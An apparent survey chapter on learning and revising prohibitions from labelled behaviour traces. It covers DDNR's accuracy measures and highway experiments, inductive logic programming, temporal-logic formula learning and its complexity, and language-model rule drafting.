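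Exceptions are awkward to express without "not". Suppose the vocabulary has cars, trucks and ambulances, and the designer wants to exempt ambulances from a limit for all vehicles. DDNR cannot add "not an ambulance". It can restrict the limit to cars and add trucks in a later revision, but only if the version for cars already fits the log better than the original. The designer could instead define "not an ambulance" as a basic fact, which DDNR would treat like any other, but she would have to think of the exception before running the algorithm.

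The two steps can apply to other kinds of norms, but the operations are specific to prohibitions. Dell'Anna and colleagues expect that extending the method to obligations will be straightforward, and the dissertation lists the corresponding operations. Making an obligation's required state more specific strengthens the norm, because fewer states then fulfil it. A norm in a richer temporal language would need new operations and new sets of states to draw facts from.

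## Measuring how well a prohibition fits the objective

DDNR keeps the most accurate of its candidate norms, so its output depends on how it measures accuracy. Dell'Anna and colleagues treat a norm as a binary classifier, a rule that sorts traces into two groups, here compliant and violating. The evaluator has already sorted the same traces into good and bad. A confusion matrix counts the traces in each combination:

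| | Norm allows the trace | Norm forbids the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Good trace | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| Bad trace | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

"Positive" refers to a good trace, so a false positive is a bad trace that the norm allows. With a burglar alarm, by contrast, a positive is the event people are worried about, and a false positive is a false alarm. The terms probably have this second sense in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, which bases its true- and false-positive rates on labels that mark violations.

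Accuracy is the share of traces on which the norm and the label agree:

accuracy = (TP + TN) / |Γ|,

where |Γ| is the number of traces. Dell'Anna and colleagues illustrate it with three candidate norms and 12 traces, six good and six bad.

| Norm | TP | FN | FP | TN | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n1 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 75% |
| n2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| n3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 66.7% |

DDNR would choose n1. However, n1 allows two of the bad traces, while n3 forbids all six at the price of forbidding four good ones. Whether n1 is really better depends on how harmful the two kinds of error are. If allowing a bad trace costs a and forbidding a good one costs b, a norm's total cost is

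a · FP + b · FN.

This gives 2a + b for n1 and 4b for n3, so n3 is the better choice when a is more than 1.5b. The designer will probably want n3 if the bad traces are crashes, and n1 if they are journeys that took slightly too long. The total for n2 is twice that for n1, whatever the values of a and b.

Accuracy is the special case in which both errors have equal weight. Dell'Anna and colleagues chose it because they make no claim about which error is worse and because their logs were, on average, split fairly evenly between good and bad journeys. DDNR also works with other measures.

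### When harm is rare

Suppose a log contains 10,000 journeys, of which 100 ended in a collision. A norm that forbids nothing classifies the other 9,900 correctly and scores 99%. A speed limit that forbids 90 of the collision journeys and 200 safe ones classifies 9,790 correctly and scores 97.9%, so DDNR would select the norm that forbids nothing.

A norm's accuracy differs from that of forbidding nothing by (TN − FN) / |Γ|, because each bad trace it forbids raises accuracy and each good one lowers it. A norm is therefore more accurate than no norm only if most of the traces it forbids are bad. Few sensible safety rules meet this standard. By the cost formula, the speed limit in this example is worth having once a collision is about 2.2 times as bad as forbidding a harmless journey.

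Dell'Anna and colleagues mention the F-measure as an alternative to accuracy. Its value depends on which class the designer treats as the one to detect. Under this literature's naming, the usual formula is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which rewards allowing good journeys and so has the same problem as accuracy. The designer should swap the two classes and use 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN).

Balanced accuracy, another common measure, is the average of the share of good traces that the norm allows and the share of bad traces that it forbids.

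| Measure | Forbidding nothing | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 97.9% |
| F-measure for good journeys | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| F-measure for bad journeys | 0% | 46.2% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50.0% | 94.0% |

Balanced accuracy can err in the other direction by giving collisions too much weight. In this log, it gives a collision journey 99 times the weight of a safe one, so a norm that forbids one collision and 98 safe journeys counts as an improvement over no norm. That may be right if the collisions are fatal, but it is surely wrong if they only scratch bumpers. The weight depends on how often collisions occur, not on how bad they are. If the designer can estimate even roughly how much worse it is to allow a collision than to forbid a safe journey, she should use that estimate to set the weight.

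She can also measure the two errors separately. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (2026) does this for learned norms that AI coding agents should follow in a particular software project. It compares a collection of 1,990 norms with one of 6,277, which includes further candidates that an automated reviewer accepted. The larger collection covers more of the 160 reference norms but has lower precision, meaning that a smaller share of its sampled norms are correct. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, decides which norms are correct, so the precision figures depend on its judgement.

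These figures count norms, but similar ones can describe which traces a prohibition forbids. The speed limit above forbids 90% of the collision journeys, and 31% of the journeys it forbids are collision journeys. The designer can see from these numbers that the limit prohibits most of the dangerous driving in the log, but that most of the drivers it affects did no harm.

### The highway experiments

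In tests of DDNR published in 2022, Dell'Anna and colleagues ran the SUMO traffic simulator 100 times. In each run they enforced one randomly chosen speed norm and recorded 1,500 vehicles on the ten-kilometre highway, with two vehicles entering at every simulation step. Each vehicle was equally likely to be a car or a truck. Cars could reach 200 km/h and accelerate twice as fast as trucks. Again, 75% of the drivers always complied with the norm, and a good journey had to meet both the CO2 cap of 100 grams per second and the time limit of 450 seconds.

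DDNR then weakened, strengthened and altered each of the 100 norms, using the log from that norm's run. The table gives averages over the runs. The four middle columns are percentages of all journeys.

| Norm | Good, allowed (TP) | Bad, allowed (FP) | Bad, forbidden (TN) | Good, forbidden (FN) | Mean accuracy | Median accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 44 | 4 | 3 | 54% | 62% |
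| Weakened | 52 | 44 | 4 | 0 | 56% | 62% |
| Strengthened | 47 | 19 | 28 | 6 | 75% | 68% |
| Altered | 48 | 18 | 30 | 4 | 78% | 76% |

The random norms initially scored 54%, hardly better than forbidding nothing, which would have scored 52.5% because that was the average share of good journeys. Most of the norms' errors were bad journeys that they allowed. Weakening can only correct errors where a good journey was forbidden. These made up 3% of journeys, and weakening corrected nearly all of them. Strengthening and alteration had far more errors to correct. After alteration, the norms forbade more than 60% of the bad journeys, up from less than 10%.

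The improvement came from choosing candidates by accuracy. When Dell'Anna and colleagues picked a candidate at random instead, the resulting norms averaged 52% accuracy for weakening and 51% for each of the other two types of revision. A typical candidate was no better than the norm it came from, and many were much worse.

The paper also reports that all three improvements are statistically significant. This is weak evidence because DDNR never lowers accuracy on the log it uses, so tests on new traces are more informative.

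### Where the gains came from

The average gain from alteration was 24 percentage points, but the median was only 10. For strengthening, the average was 21 points and the median was zero, so about half of the norms did not improve. A minority of large gains must have raised both averages. For alteration, half of the norms gained at most 10 points and another quarter gained at most 26, so the remaining quarter must have gained about 50 points or more on average. The largest gain was 88 points.

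A norm can gain that much only if it was wrong about most of the journeys in its log. At most a quarter of the vehicles in any run violated the original norm, so the worst norms were wrong mainly because they allowed bad journeys. The largest gains therefore probably came from logs in which most journeys were bad. The logs were evenly split between good and bad journeys only on average, and in at least one log almost every journey was bad. A norm that forbade everything would have scored close to 100% on that log.

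High accuracy on such a log can be worthless. Suppose the speed limit is 20 km/h and 95% of the journeys are bad because they take too long. Drivers who obey the limit stay just below 20, so a new limit of 19 forbids almost every journey in the log. Accuracy rises from around 5% to around 95%, although drivers who obeyed the new limit would take even longer. Dell'Anna and colleagues expect the norms that DDNR derives from such a log to be no better aligned than the original, but the norm in this example would score very well on their own measure of alignment.

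The study does not report how many of its gains are of this kind. A simple check would be to compare each revised norm with the better of two trivial ones, forbidding nothing and forbidding everything, on the same log. If 95% of the journeys in a log are bad, a revised norm with 95% accuracy is no more accurate than forbidding everything, so its accuracy is no evidence that it separates good journeys from bad ones.

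It would also be useful to compare DDNR with a general-purpose classifier. Alcaraz's (2026) dissertation on norm-compliant agents, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, compares a method for learning readable rules with a support vector machine, a standard classifier whose decisions are harder to interpret. If such a classifier scored 95% on the highway traces, most of DDNR's remaining errors would come from the norm language or the search. If it also scored about 78%, the traces would probably not contain enough information to predict the labels.

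### Two norms at once

In another 100 runs, Dell'Anna and colleagues enforced a random speed norm together with a random norm on following distance, and revised both with DDNR. Revising the norms separately raised their average accuracy from 50% to 74%. Revising them jointly raised the multi-norm score, which gives full credit only if both norms classify a trace correctly, from 47% to 68%, although its median rose only from 61% to 63%.

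The 74% and the 68% are on different scales, so they do not show which method is better. The study's confusion matrices allow a direct comparison. The table gives the average number of journeys, out of about 1,500.

| | Original norms | Revised separately | Revised jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both norms right | 691 | 952 | 1,004 |
| One norm right | 122 | 326 | 126 |
| Neither norm right | 688 | 224 | 372 |
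| Good journeys that violate at least one norm | 43 | 92 | 38 |
| Bad journeys that violate neither norm | 688 | 207 | 355 |

Joint revision produces more journeys that both norms classify correctly, which is what it is scored on. But a driver who breaks either norm has broken the rules. In their work on complexity, Dell'Anna and colleagues require a bad trace to violate at least one norm. By that standard, the original pairs classify 51% of the journeys correctly, the separately revised pairs 80% and the jointly revised pairs 74%.

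So which method ranks higher depends on the score. The joint search compared all combinations of candidates, including the pairs that separate revision chose, but rejected those pairs because it was maximising a different measure. Its norms forbid fewer good journeys, 38 instead of 92, so a designer who considers it much worse to restrict a harmless driver than to allow a bad journey may still prefer them.

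The distance norm contributed little. After the two norms were revised separately, the speed norm alone would have classified 79% of the journeys correctly, compared with 80% for both together. This is unsurprising because the labels depended on emissions and travel time, not safety.

### Accuracy on new traffic

A norm overfits a log when it fits accidental features that will not recur. To test for this, Dell'Anna and colleagues revised each norm using 75% of its log and measured accuracy on the other 25%. The revised norms averaged 78% accuracy on both parts, while the original norms averaged 53% on the held-out part.

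This is reassuring, but the test is not very demanding. The held-out vehicles drove on the same road in the same run, under the same original norm, and may have been stuck in the same traffic jam as the training vehicles. A norm fitted to that jam would do well on both sets of vehicles.

The other test used traffic from a simulation with no norm in force. The revised norms averaged 59% accuracy and the original ones 50%. Most of the improvement had disappeared, and the median rose by only one point, from 61% to 62%. The revised norms were 19 points less accurate than on the logs DDNR had used.

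Dell'Anna and colleagues attribute the loss to overfitting and suggest standard remedies such as cross-validation, which repeats the training and testing with different parts of the data. Yet accuracy did not fall on held-out journeys from the same run, so the norms were not simply fitted to individual journeys. A more likely explanation is that the traffic differed, since three quarters of drivers were obeying a limit in the training runs and none were in the test run. Cross-validation within a run would not reveal the effect of this difference. Revising a norm on one run and testing it on another with the same original norm would be more useful, because it would separate the effects of a particular jam from those of a change in the rules.

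The study does not give the score for forbidding nothing on the unregulated traffic, but it may well have been about 62%, which is higher than the revised norms' average. At least half of the original norms had almost no violators in their own runs, and the median share of good journeys that they allowed was 62%. If many of those limits were simply too high to affect anyone, their traffic was much like traffic without a norm. If 62% of the journeys in the unregulated traffic were good, forbidding everything would score 38% and forbidding nothing would score 62%. These scores match the revised norms' lower quartile and median on that traffic. This indirect evidence fits the suspicion that some of the revised norms forbid nearly every journey.

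The paper's closing summary reports improvements of about 30% on the given data and about 13% on unseen traces, but its tables show smaller improvements for alteration, of 24 and 9 percentage points. Converting these to relative improvements does not explain the difference, since they would then be 44% and 18%. A shorter version that Dell'Anna and colleagues published in 2023 repeats the 30% and 13% and adds no new tests. There appears to be no independent replication of the highway experiments, nor a test of DDNR in another domain.

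### How many traces are enough

Learning theory gives a standard estimate of how many traces a learner needs. It applies when the learner chooses from a finite set H of norms, finds one that fits every trace in the log, and all logged and future traces are independent draws from the same source.

Consider a norm that would misclassify more than a share ε of future traces. The probability that it nevertheless classifies all N traces in the log correctly is at most (1 − ε)^N, which is less than e^(−εN). There are at most |H| such norms, so the probability that any of them fits the whole log is less than |H| · e^(−εN). To keep this probability below δ, the learner needs

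N ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With 20 possible states and eight options for each, there are 8²⁰ = 2⁶⁰ possible prohibitions, or about 10¹⁸. For an error under 5% with 95% confidence, ε and δ are both 0.05, so N is (41.6 + 3.0) / 0.05, or about 890 traces.

This number is small for so many possible norms because N grows only with the logarithm of |H|, so each further state adds about 42 traces. N does not measure how hard it is to find a norm that fits perfectly. A log of 890 traces may contain enough information to identify a good norm even if no known algorithm can find it in reasonable time.

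Large vocabularies still need a lot of data. The highway facts about position, speed and vehicle type can produce 2,640 different states, and a learner that may choose any three sets of these states needs about 110,000 traces. DDNR considers much simpler norms. By a rough count, it could turn a given speed limit into at most about two million norms, even without the cap on combinations, and 350 traces would be enough for a set of that size. A restricted language therefore protects against memorising, as long as it still contains a norm that fits.

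The highway norms usually did not fit perfectly, and in that case the learner needs more data. For the accuracy of every norm in H on the log to be within ε of its accuracy on future traces, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

N ≥ ln(2|H|/δ) / (2ε²).

With 20 states and the same values of ε and δ, this is about 9,060 traces, ten times as many as before. With two million possible norms, a log of 1,500 traces would guarantee agreement to within about 8 percentage points.

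When harm is rare, a norm can have an error under 5% without preventing any of it. If 1% of journeys end in a collision, a norm that forbids nothing has an error of 1%. To be confident that a norm allows at most a tenth of the collisions, the designer could require an error below 0.1%. With 20 states and a perfect fit, she would need about 44,600 traces, of which about 446 would record a collision.

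The independence assumption also fails on the highway. When one slow truck delays 300 vehicles, their 300 traces provide much less information than traces of 300 journeys on different days. The designer should therefore collect traces from many separate periods, not just from more vehicles in one period.

Finally, future traces must come from the same source as the log. This is unlikely once the designer enforces the new norm, because drivers will respond to it. Collecting more data from the old traffic would not correct for this change.

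## Learning rules in other languages

To use DDNR, a designer needs only a vocabulary, a set of labelled traces and an initial norm. DDNR guarantees only that the revised norm is at least as accurate on those traces as the initial one. Other methods of deriving rules from examples guarantee more, but some require more knowledge in advance and others require a longer search.

### Revising a logic program

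Inductive logic programming produces a logic program, which is a list of if-then rules from which a solver derives conclusions. Corapi, Russo and colleagues (2011), in *Normative Design using Inductive Learning*, illustrate it with birds. Their program contains the rule "X flies if X is a bird" and the facts that a, b and c are birds and that c is a penguin. The examples are that a and b fly and c does not. The learner adds a condition to the rule, making it "X flies if X is a bird and X is not a penguin". The learner looks for the revision with the fewest changes, where deleting a rule, adding a fact, and adding or deleting a condition each count as one change.

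When the method is applied to norms, the program describes a whole institution. Its rules define which events count as which actions, when permissions start and end, and what is a violation. The designer tests the program with use cases, each consisting of a trace of events and the outcome she expects, for example that a certain download is a violation. If the program yields a different outcome, the learner searches for the smallest revision that yields the expected outcome in every use case. The designer must also specify which rules may change and which facts may appear in new conditions. The search takes longer if she allows many facts, but it may miss the right revision if she allows few.

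### A rule about crowded rooms

Morris-Martin, De Vos and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-directed Runtime Norm Synthesis*, let the agents themselves request revisions while the system is running. Their simulated agents explore the rooms of a building. An agent that encounters a violation in a room leaves and complains to a synthesiser, a program that looks after a group of agents. The synthesiser runs the learner on a trace of at most seven states around the event. In one experiment, the capacity rule got in the way of meetings, and the learner added an exception. In simplified notation, the change was:

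- Old rule: there is a violation in room L if occupancy(L) > capacity(L).
- New rule: there is a violation in room L if occupancy(L) > capacity(L) and there is no meeting in L.

De Vos (2025), in *Evolving Normative Systems*, goes through the steps for another rule in the same building, which penalises an agent for being the first to enter a room:

1. A program takes the trace with the unwanted violation and turns it into an example, namely that this violation does not hold at this step.
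2. It marks the rule as revisable. The learner may now delete any of the rule's three conditions or attach an exception.
3. The learner returns an exception that has no conditions of its own.
4. A rule with an exception for every case never applies, so the program deletes it.

Deleting one of the three conditions would not have helped, because the rule would then have applied in more situations.

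Morris-Martin and colleagues put four kinds of fault into the institution and ran the simulation eight times for each.

| Fault | Correct revision | Runs in which the learner found it |
|---|---|---|
| The first agent to enter a room gets a penalty | delete the rule | 6 of 8 |
| The rule that records who is in a room is missing | add the rule | 5 of 8 |
| The capacity rule applies during meetings | add an exception | 8 of 8 |
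| The early-arrival penalty, plus an impossible condition in another rule | delete one rule and one condition | 8 of 8 |

The failures came from incomplete traces. A synthesiser sees only the agents it looks after, so its trace may not include the state that follows the disputed action. When that state is missing, the learner has no example of what the action led to.

In the meeting experiment, the learner sometimes proposed deleting the capacity rule. This would have satisfied the agents who complained, just as deleting the early-arrival rule did. The learner cannot distinguish the two cases because a complaint doesn't indicate what the rule is for. A separate agent called the Oracle rejected the deletion after checking a list of revisions it must not accept. The Oracle therefore protects the system's objective only against bad revisions that somebody listed beforehand.

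### What the guarantee covers

Corapi and colleagues guarantee that the revised program yields the expected outcome in every use case, and that no revision with fewer changes does. A solver can establish this because the outcomes are conclusions of the program. Whether an agent has permission, or has committed a violation, follows from the events and the rules alone.

If a program contains a speed limit and a list of events, the solver can derive who broke the limit, but not whether a lower limit would have prevented a crash. To derive that, the program would also need rules about how drivers react to limits. The designer of an open system does not have such rules, because she treats the drivers as black boxes.

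She could still use the learner by translating the labels. The expected outcome would be "this trace contains a violation" for each bad trace and "this trace contains no violation" for each good one. The definition requires every expected outcome to hold, so a solution would be a set of rules that fits the log perfectly, and a single wrong label could leave the learner without one. The proof would also now be about how the rules classify recorded journeys, and would no longer cover crashes.

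Expressing outcomes in the language of the norms also lets the designer answer questions about them. Several revisions often satisfy the same use cases. Athakravi, Corapi and colleagues (2012), in *Handling Change in Normative Specifications*, choose between them by asking the designer whether a particular fact should hold. They score each possible question by the number of revisions that its less informative answer would eliminate. In a file-sharing example with four candidate revisions, one of the best questions was whether a certain download by the agent Bob was a violation. A "no" would eliminate two candidates, while a "yes" would eliminate one only if another fact was false, so that elimination counted as half.

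No question could eliminate either of the other two candidates. As printed, one of them records a download for an agent whenever some agent downloads a block from itself. A designer would probably reject that candidate as soon as she read it, but nothing in the use case would expose the mistake.

DDNR could use such questions too, since it often has to choose between equally accurate norms. In the log of four cars, limits of 90 and 100 km/h fit equally well, and the designer could choose between them if she knew whether a journey at 95 km/h in the third kilometre was good. That depends on emissions, travel time or accidents, so she may have to observe such a journey to find out.

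### The smallest temporal formula

Other researchers learn formulas of linear temporal logic. Besides "eventually" (F) and "until" (U), this language has the operators "next" (X), for the following state, and "always" (G). *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (Neider and Roy, 2025) surveys the methods. Given two disjoint sets of traces, the task is to find a smallest formula that is true of every trace in one set and false of every trace in the other. To learn a prohibition, the designer would look for a formula that is true of the bad traces, so that it describes the violation. The size of a formula is the number of different subformulas it contains. For example, p ∧ Xr has size 4, because its subformulas are p, r, Xr and p ∧ Xr itself.

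Without the size requirement, the learner could always build a fitting formula from the first point at which each pair of traces differs. For each trace in the first set, it would use "and" to join the formulas that separate that trace from those in the second set. It would then join the results with "or". The survey swaps the "and" and the "or", which does not work in general. If the first set holds the one-state traces a and b and the second holds c, for instance, the survey's version gives "a and b", which is true of none of them. Even the correct version only lists differences between recorded traces, so it is useless for new ones.

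Neider and Gavran developed a method for finding a smallest temporal formula with a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a propositional formula can be satisfied. For each size n, starting at 1, the method writes a propositional formula that is satisfiable exactly when some temporal formula of size n fits the traces. One part describes the possible structures of the temporal formula, such as which operator stands where. The other part requires the temporal formula to be true of one set of traces and false of the other. If the solver finds no solution, the method moves on to n + 1, so the first solution gives a smallest formula.

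In the truck log, p stands for "on the steep stretch", q for "large goods vehicle" and r for "faster than 15 mph". With "not", "and", "or", "next", "eventually", "always" and "until", no formula of size 3 or less separates the bad traces from the good ones, but p ∧ Xr, of size 4, does. It describes a vehicle that is on the steep stretch in the first recorded state and speeding in the second. This rule would also forbid a light vehicle to speed there, and it would allow a truck to do so if the recording started one state before the truck reached the stretch. The sensible rule, F(p ∧ q ∧ r), has size 6, so the search stops before reaching it. More traces would rule out the accidental formula, but with only five, the smallest formula is a poor guide to what the designer wants.

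### Noisy labels and good traces only

The chosen language may contain no formula that fits every label, and a perfect fit may not be desirable when some labels are wrong. Gaglione and others therefore minimise the share of traces that the formula misclassifies, which is one minus the accuracy that DDNR maximises. They use a MaxSAT solver, which must meet all hard constraints, here the structure of the formula, and meets as many soft constraints as possible, here agreement with the labels. Among the formulas with the fewest errors, the method returns one of minimum size. Graph neural networks can also learn from noisy traces. Neider and Roy list no guarantees for them, but they at least output a formula that somebody can test on the log. Alcaraz notes that when agents learn by trial and error, there is no guarantee of what exactly the system has learnt.

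If the log contains only good traces, the smallest formula that fits them is "true", which forbids nothing. Roy and others, as described in the survey, therefore add a preference for strict formulas. The user sets a maximum size, and the learner looks for a formula within that limit that is true of all the good traces and has no stricter alternative that is also true of them. Several formulas may meet this standard, because two formulas can each forbid something that the other allows. The result also depends on which traces happened to be in the log. If the fastest car drove at 83 km/h, the preference for strictness favours forbidding 84, although nothing suggests that 84 is harmful. Methods that learn from compliant behaviour avoid some of these errors by making assumptions about what the agents want.

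Other methods try candidate formulas one after another. If no formula separates the traces, such a search can run forever unless it has a stopping point. In *A framework for computing upper bounds in passive learning settings*, Bordais and Neider (2025) prove for many logics that if a separating formula exists, there is one whose size is at most the number of different meanings that formulas can have on the given examples. The search can therefore stop at that size. They also suggest searching through the meanings directly, since many formulas have the same meaning. Dell'Anna and colleagues use a similar idea in their complexity paper when they replace the three formulas of a prohibition with three sets of recorded states.

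### How hard the search is

Hardness results for learning from examples are much older than the work on norms. *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard* cites two of them for finite automata, machines that read a trace one step at a time and then accept or reject it. In 1978, Gold showed that finding the smallest automaton that fits a set of labelled traces is NP-hard. In 1993, Pitt and Warmuth showed that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a fitting automaton whose size is within a fixed power of the minimum, such as its square or cube.

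For temporal formulas without "not" and "until", the same paper shows which operators make the search hard. With a fixed alphabet, the problem is NP-complete if the language contains "next" with either "and" or "or", "eventually" with "and", or "always" with "or". It can be solved in polynomial time if the language contains none of these pairs. The hardness results require only two or three different letters in the traces. In the language with only "next" and "and", a polynomial-time method can find a formula at most three times as large as the smallest one. Trying all formulas soon becomes impractical. With two letters, the paper's upper bound on the number of formulas is about 600,000 for sizes up to 4 and about 3 × 10¹⁴ for sizes up to 10.

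Time does not have to play any part in the difficulty. Bordais, Neider and Roy (2023), in *Learning Temporal Properties is NP-hard*, translate 3SAT into traces that repeat a single state forever. Each variable has two facts, one for "true" and one for "false". With three variables, the translation works as follows:

- For each variable, the formula must be true of a trace in which both of its facts hold.
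- For each clause, the formula must be true of a trace in which exactly the facts that would satisfy the clause hold.
- The formula must be false of a trace in which no fact holds.
- The formula may have size 5 at most.

Three facts joined by "or" have size 5. To cover the first group of traces, the formula must contain one fact for each variable, which gives each variable a truth value. The clause traces then test whether these values satisfy the clauses. Most of the proof shows that more complicated formulas of size 5 cannot avoid these requirements.

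The size limit is essential here, because without it the learner could join all six facts with "or" and fit every trace. Finding a conditional prohibition, by contrast, is NP-complete even with no limit on the length of its formulas, because the deadline is hard to choose.

The results extend to logics about groups of agents. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) can express that a group has a strategy that guarantees an outcome whatever the other agents do, for instance that two drivers can together avoid a collision. *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties* (Bordais, Neider and Roy, 2024) studies ATL alongside linear temporal logic and computation tree logic, which describes branching futures. If the formula may contain any number of operators that join two parts, such as "and" or "until", learning is NP-complete in all three logics. Most of the proofs start from the hitting set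 problem, which also makes it hard to find the smallest set of forbidden states. If the number of such operators has a fixed limit, the difficulty depends on the logic, the remaining operators and, for ATL, the number of agents. Some of these restricted problems can be solved in polynomial time.

ATL would be a natural language for asking whether drivers can comply with a rule, but ATL formulas are learned from complete models. These models list the actions available to every agent in every state and the state that each combination of actions leads to. A traffic log lacks this information because it records only what the drivers did.

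### What a fixed template gains and loses

A conditional prohibition is a temporal formula with a fixed shape and three gaps to fill: the condition, the target and the deadline. The formula given earlier for a violation follows the inclusive definition of the deadline. Under the strict definition, which ignores a deadline at the first or last position, a violation is

F(condition ∧ (target ∨ X(¬deadline U target))).

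Here either the target is true in the same state as the condition, or it becomes true later and no deadline state comes in between.

The formula begins with "eventually" under either definition, so a prohibition applies wherever in the recording the behaviour occurs. The accidental rule p ∧ Xr does not fit the template because it depends on when the recording started. A reader can also restate any filled template in an English sentence, whereas temporal formulas with several nested operators are hard to read.

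The template also helps when no prohibition fits a log, because the designer then learns that the labels depend on something the norm cannot express, such as a duration or a fact that the monitor does not record. Full temporal logic can separate any two different traces, so finding a formula that fits the log does not show that the vocabulary is adequate. For example, the formula "the next state is s2" separates the trace (s1, s2, s3) from (s1, s1, s2, s3), which no conditional prohibition can do.

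Conditional prohibitions cannot express some reasonable rules. Suppose speeding (c) is harmful only after a driver has passed one warning sign (a) and then another (b). The trace (a, b, c) is bad, while (a, c), (b, c) and (a, b) are good. The temporal formula F(a ∧ F(b ∧ Fc)) separates the bad trace from the good ones. A conditional prohibition that forbids the bad trace must also forbid at least one of the good ones, because it can link only two of the three events. To express the rule as a conditional prohibition, the designer would need to add a fact, "has passed the first sign", that remains true for the rest of the journey.

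She could also combine the template with a solver. Each recorded state would have three yes-or-no variables for whether it belongs to the condition set, the target set and the deadline set. For every pair of positions in a good trace, one clause would require that the first state is not in the condition set, the second is not in the target set, or a deadline state prevents the violation. Each bad trace would have to contain at least one violating pair. A highway log of 1,500 ten-state journeys contains 82,500 pairs of positions.

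A MaxSAT solver with one soft constraint per trace would find a prohibition with the highest possible accuracy on the log. DDNR cannot guarantee this because it limits the facts it tries. However, the solver might take very long in the worst case, and it would need further constraints to prevent it from memorising individual states. The highway experiments do not compare the two methods, so they do not show how much accuracy DDNR loses by using a heuristic.

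### Rules from observed conflicts

Morales and others developed methods, including IRON and LION, that learn rules from conflicts between agents instead of labels for whole traces. Each rule forbids an action in a given state, and the methods generalise these rules where possible. For example, if a car turns left in front of an oncoming car and they collide, the new rule might forbid turning left when a car is approaching. If a collision with an oncoming truck leads to a similar rule, the methods can merge the two into one that covers any vehicle.

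Morris-Martin and colleagues describe a related system, SENSE, which derives such a rule by examining what the agents did in the time step before the conflict and forbidding the action of one of the participants. They consider the short time window and limited context a weakness. They describe IRON as similar and add that it cannot reason about how norms depend on one another.

The short window matters when the mistake happens early. A driver who follows too closely may be unable to stop when the car ahead brakes. One step before the collision, the system finds a driver who keeps going while the car in front is braking. It might forbid this, but by then the driver can't avoid the crash. A useful rule would restrict the following distance several steps earlier. A conditional prohibition can connect events that are further apart, though its learner has to find the connection by itself.

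These methods also need a way to detect a conflict, determine when it happened and identify the agents involved. This is feasible for a collision but not for the travel-time objective on the highway, because a journey that takes 451 seconds instead of 449 has no single moment at which it went wrong.

### Rules written by language models

A language model can draft a rule from a goal stated in ordinary words, without examples of good and bad behaviour. But the rule may be impossible to enforce. Suppose a restaurant records when its staff check in and wants them to turn up for their shifts. A model may write a fluent policy that relies on a tracking system the restaurant does not have or on statements from colleagues that nobody records.

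In *Grounded Normative Rule Generation with Structured Search*, Kong, Yin and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by choosing a rule's content before writing its text. Their method, GNRS-Search, divides a rule into five parts: whom it covers, what triggers it, what it requires, what counts as evidence, and how it is checked and enforced. Templates, a description of the institution, its records and a language model supply candidates for these parts. The program then tries 200 random changes to a complete rule, such as replacing the type of evidence, and uses an internal score that is higher for rules that the records can support. It accepts every change that improves the score and, to avoid getting stuck, some that lower it. Finally, it turns the chosen parts into a sentence.

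The main test covered 88 goals, with three runs each. A language model, GPT-5.1, rated the quality of the resulting texts, and a program checked whether the rule was feasible given the records.

| Method | Text quality | Rules that passed the feasibility check |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model directly | 68.8% | 0.0% |
| GNRS-Search | 81.0% | 51.1% |
| GNRS-Search without candidates from a language model | 67.2% | 77.3% |

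The language model's suggestions made the rules read better but also made them less likely to pass the automatic check. Human annotators who examined 48 tasks found a smaller difference, judging 75.0% of the full method's rules executable, against 81.3% without the language model's suggestions. They preferred the full method overall because its rules were more complete. Their audit is valuable because the automatic check agreed with their judgements on only 64% of the tasks.

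On 53 tasks based on real policies, such as the GitLab handbook, every rule from GNRS-Search passed the feasibility check. These tasks were easier in one respect because the input already listed the trigger, the required conduct and the evidence. The method depends on an accurate description of the institution. Errors in that description lowered text quality by 9.7 percentage points, while irrelevant additions lowered it by 2.1 points.

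A prohibition learned from traces largely avoids the problem of missing evidence, because it mentions only facts that the monitor records. Its connection to the objective also comes from data. GNRS-Search uses event records only as a source of events and evidence that a rule can refer to. Its inputs do not include labels for good and bad traces, and its evaluation does not test whether people who follow the rules achieve the goal. A rule that requires staff to check in before every shift could therefore score well on both measures even if it had no effect on attendance.

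## Checking that enforcing a learned prohibition serves the objective

Even if a learned prohibition fits every recorded trace and every agent obeys it, enforcing it may not serve the objective. In an invented log of 100 journeys on a ten-kilometre highway with no speed limit, sixty drivers never exceeded 90 km/h, stayed under an emissions cap and arrived within 450 seconds, so the evaluator labelled their journeys good. The other forty drove faster and exceeded the cap, so a limit of 90 km/h fits the log perfectly.

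The designer now enforces the speed limit and every driver obeys it. The forty vehicles that used to drive fast spend longer on the highway, so it is more crowded. They also take longer to overtake trucks, and queues build up behind them. Of the next 100 journeys, 50 miss the time limit.

| | Before enforcement | After enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Journeys that never exceed 90 km/h | 60 | 100 |
| Good journeys | 60 | 50 |
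| Accuracy of the limit | 100% | 50% |

Every logged journey at 90 km/h or less was good, but this does not imply that all 100 journeys would be good if every driver kept to that speed, because a journey's label also depends on the other vehicles. Let yᵢ(a₁, …, a₁₀₀) be the label of journey i when the 100 drivers' behaviours are a₁, …, a₁₀₀. The log gives the labels for one combination of behaviours, in which forty drivers went fast, but the designer needs them for a combination in which nobody does.

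A small trial might not have revealed the delay, which appears only when the rule applies to everyone. If she had persuaded five of the fast drivers to slow down, their journeys would probably have been good, because the other 35 would still have cleared the road quickly.

A norm can also forbid a symptom of the harm. If drivers switch on their hazard lights after a collision and at no other time, a ban on hazard lights fits the log perfectly. Drivers can easily obey it, but the number of collisions stays the same or rises.

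A norm can be useful without a perfect fit or full compliance, as the ban on drunk driving illustrates. The designer therefore has to check the norm's effect on the objective separately, either in a model of the system or by enforcing the norm and measuring the result.

### Social laws and model checking

A model for this purpose lists the possible states of the whole system, the actions open to each agent in each state, and the states that each combination of actions can lead to. Shoham and Tennenholtz used such models in 1995 to study social laws, which are restrictions on what agents may do. They marked some states as focal, for instance those in which a delivery robot stands at a depot. A useful law ensures that an agent in one focal state can reach another, whatever the other agents do. The law must forbid enough to keep the robots out of each other's way while still letting them make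 their deliveries.

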